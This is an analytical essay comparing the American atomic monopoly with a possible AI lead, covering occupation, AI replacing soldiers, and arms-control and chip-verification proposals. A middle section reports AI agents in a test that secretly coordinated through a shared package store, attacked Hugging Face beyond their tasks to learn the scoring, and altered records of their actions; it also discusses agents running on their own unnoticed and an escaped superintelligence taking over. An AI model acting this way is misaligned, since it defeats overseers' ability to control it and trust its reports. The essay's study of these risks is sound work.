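### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States alone had the atomic bomb, a lead in weapons as clear as any great power has had. Declassified figures show that its stockpile was small for most of that time.

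| Year | American bombs | Relations with the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Soviet diplomats concede nothing at a conference in London |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran; Moscow opposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists take full control of Poland after a rigged election |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists seize Czechoslovakia; Soviet forces blockade West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends; the Soviet Union tests its own bomb |

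Even these numbers overstate the threat. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that all the bombs were unassembled in early 1947, and that assembling one took about 40 people two days. In 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

The United States gained little that anyone can identify from its nuclear monopoly. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. During the Berlin blockade, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic weapons. He supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through by land. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from invading Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he wanted to. It did make American leaders more comfortable about having sent most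 of their soldiers home.

An attack would probably not have brought victory. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the government surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently won the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people.

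American leaders also thought they had more time. Shortly before the first Soviet nuclear test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought it would most likely happen in mid-1953. The Americans had underestimated Soviet scientists and spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the American design. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral and unpopular.

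A state with superintelligence might not face the limits that the United States faced with atomic bombs in the 1940s. The United States needed years to make a few hundred bombs, but the owner of an AI model can copy it in hours if there are chips to run the copies. American planners then had poor maps of Soviet targets, while today's planners have satellites and could use AI to search the images. Most importantly, AI might be able to police a city as well as destroy it, while atomic bombs could only destroy it.

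A state that led in AI would be worse off than Truman in one way, because its rivals could answer an attack with hundreds of nuclear weapons. Four years as the only nuclear power gave the United States little control over a determined Soviet Union, and Soviet spying showed that a lead can end sooner than its holder expects. This history does not show that a much larger advantage would fail, because the United States had few bombs and never tried to conquer anyone with them.

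### What has stopped conquerors

No conqueror has ruled the whole world. One reason is that states often unite against whoever comes close, as they did against Napoleon and Hitler. But they do not always succeed. By 221 BC the Chinese state of Qin had defeated its six main rivals one after another. Its dynasty fell within 15 years, after conscripts started a revolt. The Han dynasty then ruled most of the same territory for much of the next four centuries, so conquest can lead to lasting government, though not always under the conqueror.

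Occupying a country can take far more soldiers than defeating its government. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, proposed in 1995 that an occupier facing serious unrest needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The rule is rough, and other analysts dispute it. By this measure, occupying Iraq, which had about 25 million people in 2003, would have taken 500,000, far more than the American-led coalition sent. Occupying Russia would take about 3 million and China about 28 million, while the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty.

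Conquerors have needed fewer troops when local people helped them govern or served in their armies. After Japan surrendered in 1945, about 400,000 American troops occupied a country of some 70 million people, or fewer than six for every 1,000. They kept the emperor and governed through Japanese officials. At that ratio, occupying China would still take about 8 million troops. Britain governed more than 300 million Indians with an elite civil service of little more than 1,000 officials and an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers.

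Rulers who depend on such people can lose their support. In February 1946 thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, one of several signs that Britain could no longer count on Indians to enforce its rule. Britain left the following year. An occupier also needs workers to keep the economy running, and they can strike, hide food or do their jobs badly.

### AI in place of soldiers and officials

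AI could remove much of this dependence. Cameras and software could follow every resident of a city, drones could patrol it, and programs could collect taxes and ration food. None of these systems would refuse an order out of loyalty to the residents. If machines did the work of 19 of every 20 soldiers, an occupation of China would need 1.4 million people, roughly as many as the United States already has on active duty, instead of 28 million. If robots also ran the factories, a general strike would lose most of its force.

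The strongest argument that conquest in the age of AI could differ from all earlier conquests is that a ruler might no longer have to share power. Past conquerors usually had to, because an empire of millions needs generals, clerks and tax collectors. If a ruler could replace all of these people with AI, nobody could demand anything in return for obedience.

Resistance would still be possible. Rebels could use AI too, since open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. Finding a flaw in a drone's software would help them more than capturing a rifle, because every other drone of the same type would have the same flaw.

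### Who would control the AI

An occupier that replaced its soldiers with AI would need the AI to obey. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a large group of its own agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could break into software, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but while looking for a way to cheat, the ones with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One became an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own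 tasks to gather information for the group.

About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks, and seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would be scored. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

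These agents were not trying to seize power, and the trouble began with broken tasks and weak barriers, which engineers can repair. But an occupying government would run far more agents, arm them, and depend on their reports to know what was going on. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and tampered with their records, two of the things such a government would most need to prevent. METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale.

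Human soldiers disobey too, but rarely all at once. If each of 1,000 garrisons has a 1 percent chance of mutiny in any year, independently of the others, the ruler should expect about ten mutinies a year and can send loyal troops to each. If the garrisons instead run on copies of one model, and that model has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that affects every copy, there is about a 40 percent chance that all the garrisons will fail together at some point in 50 years. Using different models would reduce this risk, as long as they did not cooperate the way OpenAI's agents did.

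The ruler could have people check the AI's work, but that would bring back the officials whom AI was supposed to replace. A more capable AI would need more people to check it, or the ruler would have to place more trust in other AIs to do the checking. Better methods of controlling AI might solve this problem. No developer has them yet, but a state that had them would be much closer to lasting rule.

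Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control could also rule the world order its makers had hoped to lead. The world would then have a single authority, or singleton, but no state would be in charge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this could happen soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of his view that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

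### Why dominance could stop short of world government

The hardest step depends on how fast AI research speeds up. If Erdil's median date is about right, it is turning the lead into military superiority, because rivals would copy or match most of the leader's models before it could build the weapons, and they would still have their nuclear forces. If Patel is right, the leader might get past that step. Governing other states would then be the hardest step, because the leader would have to entrust it to machines that nobody yet knows how to control.

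A state could dominate others without trying to govern them. Even a state that had disarmed all its rivals might see little reason to run their schools and courts. The United States ended its occupation of Japan in 1952 but kept its bases there and a great deal of influence over Japanese foreign policy. A dominant state that got most of its wealth from AI would have even less use for foreign workers or taxes.

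The dominant state might fear that a defeated country could secretly train a superintelligence and end its dominance, and so insist on inspecting datacentres everywhere and closing any it distrusted. To enforce this against governments with their own armies, it would need the final say over the use of force in their territory, which would make it a world government. Satellites and a few inspectors might be enough if a dangerous AI project still needed a huge datacentre, but if one could fit in an ordinary office building, the dominant state would have to either police every city in the world or accept the risk.

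## Whether rivals can agree on limits without a common government

A state could get inspectors into its rivals' datacentres without defeating them, by letting their inspectors into its own. The United States and the Soviet Union made this kind of exchange at missile bases from 1988. Kissinger and Allison wanted similar arms control for AI. It would demand less of states than a global AI authority would.

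### Why rivals keep agreements

Some agreements last because neither side gains by breaking them. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack, so the promise needed no inspectors. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of accidental war without limiting weapons.

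Limits on weapons are harder to keep because a state that secretly breaks them gets ahead. The main restraint is that its rival will stop complying too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores for an AI race, once they have added the risks of racing, can illustrate this. Suppose a state gets 3 points a year while neither side races, 4 while it races alone and 1 once both race. A cheat gains one point a year until its rival finds out, then loses two points a year. If the state values each year δ times as much as the year before, and its rival would find out after k years, it should keep the agreement as long as

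δᵏ ≥ 1/3

If governments are patient (δ = 0.9), the agreement holds as long as they expect cheating to be discovered within ten years. A less patient government (δ = 0.5) would have to expect discovery within one year. Inspections help by shortening the time before cheating is discovered (k).

The calculation assumes that the rival can still respond when it discovers the cheating. If a hidden AI project could win outright before the rival discovered it, the rival could never impose the years of punishment, and even a patient government would be tempted to cheat. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner if AI can produce a decisive lead quickly.

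### What an inspector could check

Under New START, an American inspector could visit a Russian base, choose a missile and count the covered warheads on its nose. The covers hid the warheads' design.

Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design, but military AI has no equivalent safeguard. An American inspector would have to read the software of the Russian command network to confirm that no program can launch Russia's missiles, and anyone who can read that software can look for ways to break into it. The result could also be out of date by the next morning, because an engineer can replace a program in minutes, while adding warheads to a whole missile force takes months.

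Perry World House thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so the systems covered by an agreement would change over years rather than months. Much of the technology also comes from companies whose standards and testing practices are partly public, and an agreement could refer to these more easily than to a secret programme. That is a good reason to expect that rivals could agree on how to test military software, though each would still have to take the other's word that it had run the tests.

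### Treaties and talks since 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding and did not define control. About 60 states have endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia have not. An early version of the declaration called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not.

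New START expired the same month. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's build-up. In May the five-yearly review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus for the third time in a row, though the treaty remains in force. The conference's chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

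Talks on nuclear weapons had also stopped. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the United States broke off its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Chinese officials met American officials once, in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed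 the same sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

It was a more hopeful sign that Xi's statement, as the Arms Control Association points out, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up, which he called a hard thing to do. That would leave about 1,700 weapons in the American stockpile, still more than two and a half times as many as China has.

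The two countries have moved faster on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to new safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, as part of trade negotiations. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

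The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He went further after Shenzhen, when AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

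This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is looser. Even an officer who approves a program's advice without checking it is "involved", and Bessent did not say which operations count as major. The two governments published a matching text for the incident channel, but they have not done so here. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but describes no specific mechanism. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

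### Rules for autonomous vehicles and AI accidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit weapons. It outlasted the Cold War, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

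In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces. A rule might, for example, require a drone boat to stay 500 metres from any foreign warship and to show a signal that nobody is steering it. The warship's crew could see whether the boat obeyed, so neither side would have to reveal its software.

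Blame would be harder to settle than in 1972, when a navy could discipline the captain responsible. If a drone breaks the rules, its owner has to find out whether an officer, a software fault or the other side's jamming caused the violation, and then convince a suspicious rival. A drone's good behaviour in peacetime is also weak evidence of how its software would act in a war. Still, a state can forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. When a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested but did not retaliate.

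The United States and China have a new channel for incidents involving AI models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI accidents might fail because the warning comes too late. OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, China might well have found the intruders before any American could warn it. The United States could then have used the channel only to explain that the attack was an accident, which a state that had attacked on purpose would also say. Records of the agents' instructions might convince Chinese officials that it was an accident, but could also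 show them how American models work.

A phone call between rival governments can help in a crisis only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### A formal pledge of human control

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls on the main nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He considers the present consensus necessary but insufficient because it has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account.

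Nobody could verify such a pledge directly, but most states would gain little by breaking it. Commanders want to control their own weapons, as Horowitz argues, and an automatic launch system cannot deter enemies who don't know it exists. Secrecy would matter less to a government that wanted the system to retaliate if its leaders were killed, which may be why the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter. The pledge would therefore be least reliable in the states that most fear an attack on their leaders, perhaps North Korea and Pakistan.

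It would also leave out the uses of AI that seem more likely to cause a mistake, such as early warning and software that lists a president's options. Kimball's other proposal partly addresses this. He wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might stop a program from putting missiles on higher alert until two officers had confirmed the order.

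American regulators introduced something similar after the flash crash of 2010, when they required stock exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moved too fast. But a trading pause stops everyone at once, while a firebreak would slow only the side that installed it. In a crisis, a general who suspected that the enemy had switched off its firebreak would want to do the same.

### Chips that can prove how they are used

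Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest checking compliance with a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor would monitor the chip's work, compare it with agreed rules and sign a report with a secret key. A foreign government could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. Reports from a datacentre might show, for example, that none of its chips had taken part in a training run above a certain size. The design would be public, so that every side could search it for hidden flaws.

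A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes agreements in which the chips only report what they have done from agreements in which they block operations that break the rules. Governments have to respond to reported violations themselves, while chips that block violations enforce the rules automatically, at least until somebody breaches the casing. A great power could attack the casing with far better equipment than a thief has.

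Chips without the processor, including those already in use, are a greater difficulty. Suppose a country has 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for the project in the earlier example of falling chip requirements. With cooling, they would use about 1.4 kilowatts each, or 140 megawatts in total, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Spies could therefore look for the power lines and waste heat. Four years later, the same project would need so few chips that it would use less than 2 megawatts and be much harder to find.

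China would also have to put the processors into its own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. In November the United States tightened its restrictions again, including on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas datacentres. This policy of keeping the best chips from China leaves fewer chips that the two countries could monitor together.

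### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

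The G20 is a sensible place to start negotiating limits because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India, though not Pakistan or North Korea. But it has no inspectors or courts, and its declarations are not binding. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, so he may accept limits in principle but reject independent checks.

Even willing governments would not know exactly what to check. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). An outside expert could confirm that a company had run the agreed tests, but not that a model that passed them was safe.

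### Agreed limits on AI ability

On the same day as Burnham's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

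They suggest limiting models by their perplexity, a proposal that comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well, on average, the model predicted the words that did come next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a minimum perplexity for all models.

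Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. This can make a model much better at breaking into networks, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep building more dangerous systems.

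Even a better measure would not settle who has to obey it. A deal among American companies would not cover Chinese developers or secret military projects. China might welcome a limit that American companies would reach first, but Washington could refuse it for the same reason. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he believes a slowdown would help China catch up.

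### Who inspects, who enforces and who can leave

| Agreement or proposal | Who inspects | Who enforces | Whether a member can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, now expired | Each side inspected the other | Nobody, though the other side could respond in kind | Yes, on three months' notice |
| Incidents at Sea | Each navy watches the other | Nobody | Yes, on six months' notice |
| American and Chinese incident channel | Nobody, since each side chooses what to report | Nobody | Yes, by not answering |
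| Pledge of human control | Nobody so far | Nobody so far | Not settled |
| Manchester Compact | Independent experts, not yet named | Nobody so far | Presumably |
| Limits on AI ability | Not settled | Probably the companies themselves | Presumably |
| Chips that report | The chips, whose design every side can check | Governments | Yes, by replacing the chips |
| Chips that refuse | The chips | The chips, under rules that somebody has to write | Only by finding other chips |

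Almost none of these proposals would move authority above the state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already goes further than most of them, because its inspectors work for an international agency, which can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council. But the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, can veto any action against themselves. Smaller states can leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm.

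Chips that refuse to break agreed rules could limit a state's sovereignty, depending on who can change the rules. If every great power could veto changes, they would all remain sovereign. If a majority could decide, a state's own chips might enforce a rule it had rejected. A state whose drones, radars and command posts ran on such chips would then have given the majority some control over its army, which is close to giving up the final say over the use of force. To regain that control, it would have to make its own chips. China is already trying to, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.
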